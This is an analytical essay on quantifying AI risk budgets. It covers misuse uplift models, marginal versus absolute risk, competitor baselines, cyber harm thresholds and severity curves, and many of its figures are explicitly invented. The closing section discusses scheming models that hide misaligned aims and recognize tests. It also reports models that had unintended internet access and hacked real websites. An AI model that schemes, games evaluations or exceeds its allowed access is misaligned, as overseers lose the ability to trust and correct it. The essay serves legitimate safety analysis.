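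p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The uplift is the difference between two risks:

U = R(safeguarded assistant) − R(no assistant)

The paper gives no values for the number of attempts, the damage or the success curves; its example settings are on an interactive website. The figures below are invented. Each success counts as one catastrophe (D = 1), so R is the expected number of catastrophes per year, which is almost the same as the probability of a catastrophe that year when both are small. Attackers make 10 attempts a year; 80% of them give up after two months and 20% after twelve.

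| Scenario | Success in 2 months | Success in 12 months | Average | R per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.025% | 0.5% | 0.12% | 1.20% |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 0.115% | 0.023% | 0.23% |

In the last row, an attacker who works for twelve months spends eight of them evading safeguards, and so gets only as far as four months of unrestricted use would allow. Safeguards reduce the risk the assistant adds from 1% a year to 0.03%.

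The paper's formula for R(no assistant) must contain a misprint, because it uses p_pre where the definitions require p_none. Taken literally, the formula would put the baseline in this example at 1.20% and the uplift at −0.97%, and no safeguarded assistant could appear to add risk.

### What the difference depends on

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative:

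- Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Safeguards don't change which requests attackers make or in what order.
- Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and would gain little from more.

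The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed is a weak point. If the assistant encouraged two more people a year to try, the risk with the assistant would be 12 × 0.023%, or 0.276%. The uplift would rise from 0.03% to 0.076%, even if the safeguards worked as well as the red team had found.

The assumption about requests can make the uplift negative even with the correct formula. Suppose evading safeguards took so long that twelve months of effort got an attacker only as far as two months of unrestricted use. R would fall to 0.05%, well below the 0.20% for no assistant. Some attackers might waste their time like this, but a sensible one would continue without the assistant. An evaluator should therefore not let p_post fall below p_none.

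It is also harder to be conservative about a difference than about a single risk. An upper bound on U requires a high estimate of the risk with the assistant and a low estimate of the risk without it. Experts who exaggerate the baseline out of caution make the assistant look safer. If the true baseline were 0.18% instead of 0.20%, the uplift would be 0.05% instead of 0.03%, so a 10% reduction in the baseline would raise the uplift by two-thirds.

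Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that it is still generally more helpful than no model. That seems right for comparing two sets of safeguards, where many errors would cancel out. But a budget requires an estimate of U itself, which is much harder to defend.

The estimate can also go out of date as people find new jailbreaks after release, so the developer keeps the red team working and commits to correcting any dangerous deployment within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. The same reasoning would not work for a harm that takes only a few days or a handful of requests. AISI, the UK institute that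 helped write the paper, presents the method as one possible path in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, and expects developers to adapt it to other threats.

### Adding a marginal bound to an absolute one

Suppose the budget for the deployment is 0.1%, and the developer also has an argument that the risk of losing control of the assistant is at most 0.05% a year.

| Threat | Risk without the deployment | Risk with it | Added risk |
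|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.20% | 0.23% | 0.03% |
| Loss of control | 0% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Total | 0.20% | 0.28% | 0.08% |

The total added risk is 0.08%, which fits the budget, but the total absolute risk is 0.28%, nearly three times the budget. The decision therefore depends on which kind of risk the budget limits. The safeguards case's main claim is that the assistant "does not increase risks in class X above some threshold T", where T could limit either the increase or the resulting total. Because the uplift model produces a difference, T has to be a limit on the increase.

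The developer could not meet an absolute budget of 0.1% here, since misuse alone carries a 0.20% risk even if the developer deploys nothing. This is a good reason to hold a single developer to a marginal limit, but it doesn't justify society ignoring the 0.28%.

A developer can combine the two kinds of bound if it measures every threat against one stated counterfactual, meaning a description of the world in which the deployment does not happen. Call that world C. The budget condition becomes

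[R₁(deployment) − R₁(C)] + … + [Rₙ(deployment) − Rₙ(C)] + u ≤ B

Here B and the allowance for unlisted threats, u, are also amounts of added risk. An absolute bound on a threat's risk can go into the sum unchanged only if that threat poses no risk in C, as with loss of control in the table.

Suppose instead that other companies' systems already created a 0.15% risk of loss of control, and the deployment raised it to 0.20%. Adding the marginal 0.03% for misuse to the absolute 0.20% gives 0.23%. The true added risk is still 0.08%, and the total is 0.43%. The mixed figure is a valid upper limit on the added risk, because a threat's absolute risk can't be smaller than the part the deployment contributed, but it is far below the total.

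All the increases also have to be in percentage points, not percentages of a baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attacks, because heart attacks already kill so many more people. In the table, misuse rises by 15% of its baseline, but loss of control has no baseline, so its increase can't be given as a percentage of one.

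The union bound applies to probabilities but not to differences between them, so an evaluator can't simply add the bounds on each threat's added risk. For example, two threats might each have a 0.2% probability in C and always occur together, making the chance of at least one catastrophe 0.2%. If a deployment left both probabilities unchanged but made the threats never coincide, that chance would double to 0.4%, even though the added risk from each threat would be zero. An evaluator can avoid the problem by adding expected numbers of catastrophes, which sum exactly, or by showing that the deployment prevents none of the catastrophes that would have happened anyway.

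### Harms that only one system could cause

For some threats, it makes little difference whether a developer bounds added risk or absolute risk. If a catastrophe could come only from this system, its probability without the system is zero, so the added risk equals the absolute risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates and case studies to estimate the risk without language models, then calculates how much the models add. It notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline.

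Whether loss of control has a baseline risk depends on how the developer defines the threat. There is no baseline if the threat is that this particular model escapes human control, since that can't happen in a world without the model, but there is one if the threat is that any AI system escapes and other companies already run systems that could.

The added risk also depends on what would happen without the release. If the company would otherwise keep the model for internal use, the model could still escape from the company's servers. Suppose that risk is 0.02% a year and release would raise it to 0.05%. A budget for the release would count only the extra 0.03%. The other 0.02% would appear in no budget unless evaluators treated internal use as a separate deployment.

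### Which world to compare with

The safeguards case defines its baseline as "No AI assistant deployed". This could mean a world without any AI assistants, or today's world without this particular one. Continuing the invented example, in which misuse carries a 0.23% risk once the assistant is available, the choice could change the result sixfold:

| Baseline | Misuse risk in that world | Risk the assistant adds |
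|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| AI tools already in common use | 0.21% | 0.02% |
| Those tools plus a competitor's new, weakly protected model | 0.225% | 0.005% |

If misuse had a share of 0.025%, the assistant would fail under the first baseline and pass under the other two.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' policies, found that the policies don't consistently state which kind of baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline might include only technology from 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Like Ziosi and colleagues, the review warns that a post-AI baseline can hide a growing total risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad risk management to judge each new open-weight model (one that anyone can download)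 against the last.

A post-AI baseline fits the decision a developer faces, because a company can't undo its competitors' releases. The effect of its own release is the change it makes to the world as it is. A pre-AI baseline also becomes harder to estimate each year, because nobody can observe how often attacks would now succeed without modern AI. However, a budget is meant to limit the combined effect of many decisions, and it can't do that if the baseline rises after each one.

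European transport regulators use a similar-looking principle, known by its French acronym GAMAB, which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so total risk stays level if the new train is equally safe, whereas a new AI model is usually available alongside existing models and can add to total risk.

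### Judging risk against competitors

Using competitors' models as the baseline can justify weaker safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. They found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to it explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

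OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, was among the most detailed. *Updating our preparedness framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

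Meta's 2025 framework included the comparison in its definition of critical risk. A model reached that level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". On a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would reach the critical level, because attackers without access to one could use the other.

One reasonable argument for such policies is that if an attacker can already use an equally capable model with weak safeguards, strong safeguards on a second model may prevent very little harm, yet they cost money and take time. Anthropic has argued more broadly that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research.

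Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but doubt that companies can make this comparison well. A company would have to know how capable a competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work. Developers struggle to assess even their own models, and they keep some safeguards confidential. Competitive pressure would also encourage the company to conclude that its rival is less careful.

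The comparison can fail even with perfect information. Attackers may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, may find it hard to switch, or may do more damage by using two models together. For accidents, such as harmful health advice, risk grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, where adding a second similar model could double the probability. In these cases, a competitor's recklessness does little to reduce the harm a company would add by weakening its own safeguards.

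Small increases in risk can also accumulate across companies. Suppose each developer is allowed to add 0.01% a year, measured against the models already on the market. Twelve developers could all comply and together add 0.12%, more than the whole budget of 0.1%. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and contrast it with a sudden "race to the bottom", in which one company drops its safeguards and the rest follow. Koessler and colleagues raise the related concern that, if companies count the systems their competitors are expected to release, each might behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will.

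When several developers could each cause the same catastrophe, their marginal risks can add up to far less than the total. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter replied with an example in which it is much lower. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system capable of killing everyone, and each has a 10% chance of making its system safe. The first system built decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points.

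If each of the three developers counted only the risk it adds to that from the other two, their figures would add up to 8.64%, about a tenth of the real risk. If each counted the risk it adds to that from earlier developers, the figures would be 72%, 14.4% and 2.88%, which add up to the real total of 89.28%. But this method attributes most of the risk to the first developer, although all three behave identically.

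The gap is much smaller when risks are low and independent, but low risks can be correlated. If three systems shared a flaw with a 0.05% chance of making them all cause the same catastrophe, each developer could correctly report that its own system added no risk. Williams and colleagues describe a legal parallel in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all of them liable.

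Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, but let it lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, observe that the company used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if others fell short, and now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

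The new policy also requires more disclosure. For each threat, Anthropic must analyze the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

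Williams and Freund worry that dropping the earlier commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They still prefer the new approach to retaining a commitment that the company would probably break. They argue that the old clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

Reporting absolute and marginal risk together makes it harder to hide a growing total behind small increases. But the policy does not require either assessment to be quantitative, and it covers only one company. To enforce a budget for the whole industry, someone would have to collect comparable figures from every developer, choose a baseline that does not change with each release, and have the authority to refuse a deployment even when it would add little risk.

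## The 2026 threshold proposal: adding dollars, deaths and rates of progress

Evaluators need a common unit to compare risks across developers or add them up. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed common thresholds for the three dangers that the main AI companies track: cyberattacks, biological weapons, and automated AI research, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. They chose to measure the first two by expected harm. They set the threshold for cyberattacks at a very large sum of money, gave no figure for biological weapons, and proposed a limit on the rate of progress for AI research.

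### The formula and the method behind it

The proposal divides misuse into pathways, each combining a kind of attacker with a kind of attack. The expected harm per year from one pathway is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with and without AI, summed over all pathways:

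ΔE[H] = Σ (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Like the uplift in the misuse safeguards case, this is a marginal figure.

The approach draws on work by SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out its six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining attackers, targets and methods. SaferAI's categories for cyberattacks gave 560 combinations, which it cut to a short list of plausible and important ones.
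2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these values without AI, using incident data and case studies.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI system could help.
5. Ask experts what each value would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
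6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, many times over, to get a distribution for the yearly harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied these steps to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts each had to make 50 estimates. For the other eight, the researchers relied on a language model playing five different experts.

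In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the values compounds these gaps, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

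They also did not add the nine scenarios together. To get credible estimates, they had to define each scenario so narrowly that the nine cover only part of cyber risk. SaferAI would like a "total risk" figure to compare with society's tolerance, but leaves it to future research. For now, it suggests translating a general threshold into a limit for each risk model. That would require an allocation rule, which it does not supply.

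### How the cyber sum reaches $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues instead started with a total and divided it up. Their baseline without AI was an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They split this among ten pathways and estimated how much harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public API, the interface that lets customers' software call a model.

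| Attackers, from least to most skilled | Attacks | Baseline harm per year | Harm AI adds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Phishing for passwords, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Tier 2 | Email fraud, ransomware against small companies | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Tier 3 | Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Tier 4 | Attacks through unknown software flaws or suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
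| Tier 5 | Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

For example, the baseline for password phishing is 80 million attempts a year. AI adds 20%, or 16 million attempts. Of these, 12% succeed at an average cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $19.2 billion a year.

The overall sum is about 68 times the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference. The two least skilled tiers account for $49.65 billion of the sum, or 73%.

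Restricting access reduces the sum to $39.3 billion with safety filters on the API, and to $0.32 billion with access only for vetted customers. Releasing the model's weights would instead double the sum to $135.8 billion. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what public access allows. These results depend on the researchers' own guesses about how well each restriction works, which they describe as targets for auditors to check.

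### How much weight the sum can bear

All the dollar results are proportional to the baseline. At the ends of the baseline's confidence interval, the harm from public access would be $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion. Even if the baseline were only the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues regard as far too low, that harm would be about $2.3 billion. Under their model, the conclusion that public access exceeds the reference is therefore much firmer than any particular figure.

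The division into pathways is weaker because Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and damages so that the ten rows would add up to $500 billion. They acknowledge that the dominance of low-skill attacks is therefore a modeling choice and not a finding, and they call all their input values illustrative.

One of those inputs, the success rate of attacks on large companies, has two estimates. The model uses 60%, because Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in six of ten trials. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues report this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52.4 billion.

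Other choices have larger effects. The calculation applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attempts, as if existing attackers would not use the model. If existing attackers in the first three tiers reached the same rates, they would add another $96.5 billion. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to defenders from AI. If defensive AI canceled out all the added harm in the first two tiers, $18.25 billion would remain.

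The pathways also overlap. A criminal may use a phished password to launch a ransomware attack, so the same loss could appear in two rows. Anterola and colleagues say they treat the pathways as "additively separable" for transparency, and recommend that a mature model use an attack tree that counts each final outcome once. The sum can still be correct when pathways depend on each other, as long as it counts each dollar only once and the ransomware estimates reflect AI's effect on phishing.

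The sum also does little to distinguish dangerous models from safer ones. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, about 50 times the reference, because most of the harm comes from simpler attacks. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on the simulated attack rather than the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole attack at least once, within a number of trials and a computing budget that are both fixed in advance.

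### A yearly sum against a single incident

The $1 billion reference comes from SB-53, whose trigger is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The cyber sum covers millions of events a year. An expected harm of $1 billion a year could mean one $1 billion catastrophe every year. A budget that allowed a 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe per year would allow $1 million in expected harm, so the reference is 1,000 times looser than that budget. It is very strict as a limit on ordinary crime, though, because 100,000 successful phishing attacks at $10,000 each would use it up.

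The model's inputs also allow a rough estimate of the annual probability of catastrophe, which is what a catastrophe budget limits. Only the two pathways in tier 5 have an average harm above $1 billion. AI adds 1.2 attempts a year on critical infrastructure, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and 0.24 attempts a year to compromise a whole country, each with a 0.1% chance. The combined probability is about 0.26% a year, or 2.6 times a budget of 0.1%, whereas the dollar sum was 68 times its reference.

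Even this figure could be much too low, because an average doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. Attacks through suppliers cause $500 million in harm on average, and AI adds 0.35 successful attacks a year. If one in ten of those added attacks caused more than $1 billion in damage, the probability of a catastrophe would rise by about 3.5 percentage points. An evaluator would need to know how widely the damage from a successful attack varies, but the model has only one figure for each pathway.

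SaferAI's simulations only partly solve this problem. The experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about averages, not the spread of individual outcomes, so the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare disasters. SaferAI recommends modeling such risks separately. Murray and colleagues add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount, which is how risks need to be expressed for a risk budget.

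### Why the three domains have no grand total

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but measure harm in casualties. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and would multiply the chances of success at each stage. However, they give no values for the number of attempts or the casualties per attack, so they don't reach an estimate of total harm.

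The reason is a lack of data. Researchers can check cyber estimates against records such as breach reports, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. The closest evidence comes from trials in which people wrote plans with and without AI help. In Anthropic's trials, one model raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and a later one by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The samples were small, and Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful.

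In any case, a ratio like this must be multiplied by a baseline risk before it can be included in a sum. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a biological threshold should look like once experts have produced the missing estimates, rather than proposing one that regulators could use today.

If there were a casualty figure, adding it to the cyber sum would require putting a price on each life. Government agencies use such prices in cost-benefit analysis, but Anterola and colleagues avoid them here because the choice is contestable. At an invented price of $10 million per life, a risk with 10 expected deaths a year would come to $100 million, or about 0.15% of the cyber sum.

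For automated AI research, the proposal sets a threshold on the rate of progress instead of estimating harm, because there is no precedent for modeling the harm. The threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This matches the language in company policies. OpenAI's policy refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's refers to double the usual rate over one year. If "several" means three, both amount to an extra year of progress.

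Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier, a rate of about 44 points a year. That was 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, so the model did not cross the threshold.

An evaluator can't add a rate of progress, such as "2.7 times the trend", to a number of dollars or deaths. Much of the danger from faster progress also comes from worsening other threats, because defenders have less time to prepare and new models are harder to understand. An evaluator could account for this by raising the estimates for those threats, or by shortening the deployment window so the estimates don't go out of date.

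The proposal was meant to make companies' thresholds comparable, and three separate tests can do that. But a system could pass all three and still carry too much total risk. A better common unit for a budget would be the probability that a deployment causes an event above the SB-53 threshold. This unit avoids putting a dollar value on lives, but it does not distinguish an attack that kills 60 people from one that kills a million.

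### Three ways to treat unequal severity

Suppose one threat has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, and another has a 0.001% chance of killing 1 million. Each has an expected harm of 10 deaths. The kind of limit determines whether they are equally acceptable, as the table shows with invented figures.

| Limit | 1,000 deaths at 1% | 1 million deaths at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 20 expected deaths | Uses half the budget | Uses half the budget |
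| Severity bands: 2% for 1,000 to 999,999 deaths, 0.0001% for 1 million or more | Passes | Fails, at ten times the limit |
| Curve: 2% at 1,000 deaths, falling tenfold each time deaths rise tenfold | Passes | Passes, at half the limit |
| Steeper curve: 2% at 1,000 deaths, falling a hundredfold each time deaths rise tenfold | Passes | Fails, at 500 times the limit |

Koessler and colleagues describe a similar choice between defining a risk threshold with a single pair of values for likelihood and severity, such as an expected value, and using several pairs, which seems to be much more common. Aviation uses severity bands, with separate limits for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures. Bands are easy to explain, but they create jumps at their edges. In the table, the permitted probability falls from 2% to 0.0001% when the death toll rises from 999,999 to 1 million.

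The F–N curve used by safety engineers avoids the jumps. It limits the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people, and its slope expresses how much worse society considers one large disaster than many small ones. On the gentler curve, ten accidents that each kill 1,000 people count the same as one that kills 10,000. On the steeper curve, the single large accident counts ten times as much as the ten smaller ones combined.

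Curves and bands both work with the budget condition, but the developer has to meet it at every level of severity. If Fᵢ(N) is the probability that threat i kills at least N people, and u(N) is the allowance for unlisted threats, then

F₁(N) + F₂(N) + … + Fₙ(N) + u(N) ≤ F_max(N) for every N

The union bound applies at each level, and each threat's share of the budget can differ between levels. For example, cyberattacks might get most of the budget for events that kill 1,000 people, while biological weapons might get most of the budget for events that kill a million.

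This requires much more information than a single total, since four threats and three severity bands would need twelve bounds. A gentle curve can also permit much more expected harm than a steep one. If the total risk were exactly at the limit for every death toll from 1,000 to 8 billion, the gentler curve in the table would allow about 340 expected deaths, and the steeper one about 40. A regulator could use a curve and also cap the expected total.

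### Objections to a single expected-harm figure

In a sum of expected harms, many small losses can outweigh a rare disaster. In the cyber model, AI adds $19.2 billion a year in expected harm through password phishing but about $2.4 million through attacks that compromise a whole country. If the second risk became 100 times worse, the total would rise by 0.35%, and a developer could offset that by cutting the phishing harm by less than 1.3%.

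Someone who favors using expected harm could reply that this is the right result, because phishing does real damage and, if the estimates are correct, preventing it would help more people. That is a good argument for including phishing in public policy decisions. But the trade relies on the estimate for national-scale attacks, which has far less data behind it than the estimate for phishing. A safety case about catastrophe can also leave out small incidents, or keep a separate limit for the worst events so that reductions elsewhere can't offset them.

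Extinction raises a different problem because it may have no finite monetary value. If it counts as an infinite loss, any nonzero chance of it makes the expected harm infinite. A deployment with a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then look no better than one with a one-in-ten chance, and neither could fit a finite budget.

One answer is to count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. If there were no other risks, a budget of 20 expected deaths would then allow up to a 1 in 400 million chance of extinction, which is within the range Stuart Russell recommended. This count leaves out everyone who would otherwise have lived later, and including them could make extinction outweigh everything else in the sum. The better answer is a separate limit on the probability of extinction, which does not require putting a price on extinction. Setting the limit still requires a moral judgment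 about how much risk is tolerable, and someone has to estimate the probability.

A single figure such as "10 expected deaths" also doesn't show whether the threat is a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths or a 0.001% chance of 1 million, or whether the estimate comes from incident records or guesswork. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller format, in which assessors place each risk in a severity band and a likelihood band, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. The paper argues that bands, each covering perhaps a factor of ten, suit new or rare dangers better than precise probabilities.

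The report card includes aggregated estimates alongside such details. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs a yes or a no, so the risks have to be combined somehow. But wide bands can make the answer unclear. If four threats each have a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, the upper limit on their combined probability is between 0.04% and 0.4%, so an evaluator can't tell whether they fit a budget of 0.1%.

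The cautious approach is to add the upper ends and reject the deployment. A regulator could also set two limits, as the UK does for nuclear plants. Koessler and colleagues report that the UK considers a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. An AI developer whose total fell between two such limits might have to reduce the risk further or find better evidence before deploying.

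## Scheming: an argument with no agreed probability

Analysts need some evidence to set the ends of even a wide likelihood band. They can get it from breach reports for cyberattacks and from component tests for airplanes, but they have almost nothing comparable for scheming. A scheming model hides its unintended aims until it can act on them, so before then a developer could see the same good results from it as from an honest model.

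### Why test results and history don't give a probability

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. An honest model would pass the developer's tests 99% of the time. A scheming model, which recognizes most tests, would pass 90% of the time (these figures are invented). If the model passes, the chance that it is scheming becomes

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 18.5%

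More tests of the same kind would add little, because a model that recognizes one would probably recognize the rest. The result depends mostly on the initial 20%, and nobody has data to support that figure.

Counting failures in tests also doesn't give the probability that a model has hidden aims. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept what remains after such mitigation as residual risk. But a careless model with no hidden aims could misbehave in 1% of tests, and so could a scheming model that occasionally gives itself away.

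Historical rates don't provide a good estimate either. There is no record of an AI system causing a catastrophe by scheming, but this may be because no model has schemed or because no scheming model has had a good enough opportunity.

### Greenblatt's 3%

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how far evidence could lower the probability of scheming. He considered an AI that surpasses top human experts and is built within four years. He asked whether its developer could show that the company would cause less than a 0.25% existential risk (a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) over its lifetime.

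Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that all the evidence would look favorable, including the model's architecture, its behavior, and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. Even then, he could imagine lowering his probability of scheming only to about 3%. To lower it further to 0.25%, he wrote, the developer would need another argument with a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1, meaning evidence that is 13 times as likely to appear when the system is safe as when it isn't.

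The arithmetic uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

3% is odds of 0.03 / 0.97 = 0.0309

0.25% is odds of 0.0025 / 0.9975 = 0.00251

0.0309 / 0.00251 ≈ 12.3

Greenblatt's 13 is therefore correct if the ratio must be a whole number. A ratio of 12 would leave a risk of 0.257%, just above the 0.25% limit, and a ratio of 13 would leave 0.237%. The calculation treats scheming as certain to end in disaster unless the further argument shows otherwise. If the developer instead shows that a scheming model would probably fail to cause a disaster, the risk is the probability of scheming multiplied by the probability of disaster given scheming. The second probability would have to be at most 0.25% / 3%, or 8.3%, which is a twelvefold reduction from certainty.

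Greenblatt doubted that developers could achieve this. He estimated about a 40% chance that they could not feasibly get even a tenfold reduction from a control argument without making the company uncompetitive. A tenfold reduction would leave a risk of 0.3%, which is above his limit.

All of these figures are Greenblatt's own judgment, and he expects estimates of scheming risk to depend heavily on people's initial views. Someone four times as optimistic might estimate 0.75% instead of 3%, and would then need only a threefold reduction to meet his 0.25% limit. He was also sympathetic to a limit of 1%, which would require a threefold reduction from 3%. But he thought that 0.25% should ideally cover the whole industry forever, so a company that made up a fifth of the industry would get 0.05% and need a sixtyfold reduction.

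His estimates are for a future system and are weak evidence of the probability that a current model is scheming. But they show how far an argument has to lower the probability when evaluators start from a few percent and the budget is a fraction of one percent. Going from 3% to a budget of 0.1% would require a thirtyfold reduction, or a 120-fold reduction if scheming had only a quarter of that budget.

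### How Anthropic words the risk

Anthropic has repeatedly assessed current models for what it originally called sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. Scheming is one way this could happen. Anthropic states the results of these assessments in words rather than numbers.

Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine routes to catastrophe. Bowman found that the usual division into capability, alignment and control arguments did not fit current models well. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* extended the exercise to all the company's models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* followed in April 2026, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* raised the rating.

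| Report | Main models | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

The ratings are not strictly comparable because the February report's definition included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the August report's definition excluded honest mistakes. The rating rose even though the definition narrowed.

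The August report has a structure that could produce a number. Anthropic divides misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that would appear across a broad range of inputs, and unknown problems that would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind,

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm not prevented

Anthropic fills in the terms with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company considered the resulting risk very low but rated it "low" because its uncertainty had grown. He agrees with the higher rating, adding that Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total must be at least "low". A total can't be smaller than its largest part, and this applies to verbal ratings as long as they have a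 fixed order.

Mowshowitz is less convinced that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model. He points out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after a similar problem at OpenAI. He also doubts that ruling out the report's eight routes rules out all others, since Anthropic had prepared for those eight in particular.

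METR, an independent evaluator, has mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions but disputed some of the reasoning. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It mainly disagreed about how well Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect a problem. The model might have recognized the tests, and METR noted some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. METR's confidence also rested partly on the model's having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against problems that show up quickly, but it is weak evidence against scheming, because a scheming model could behave well for weeks while it waited for a better opportunity.

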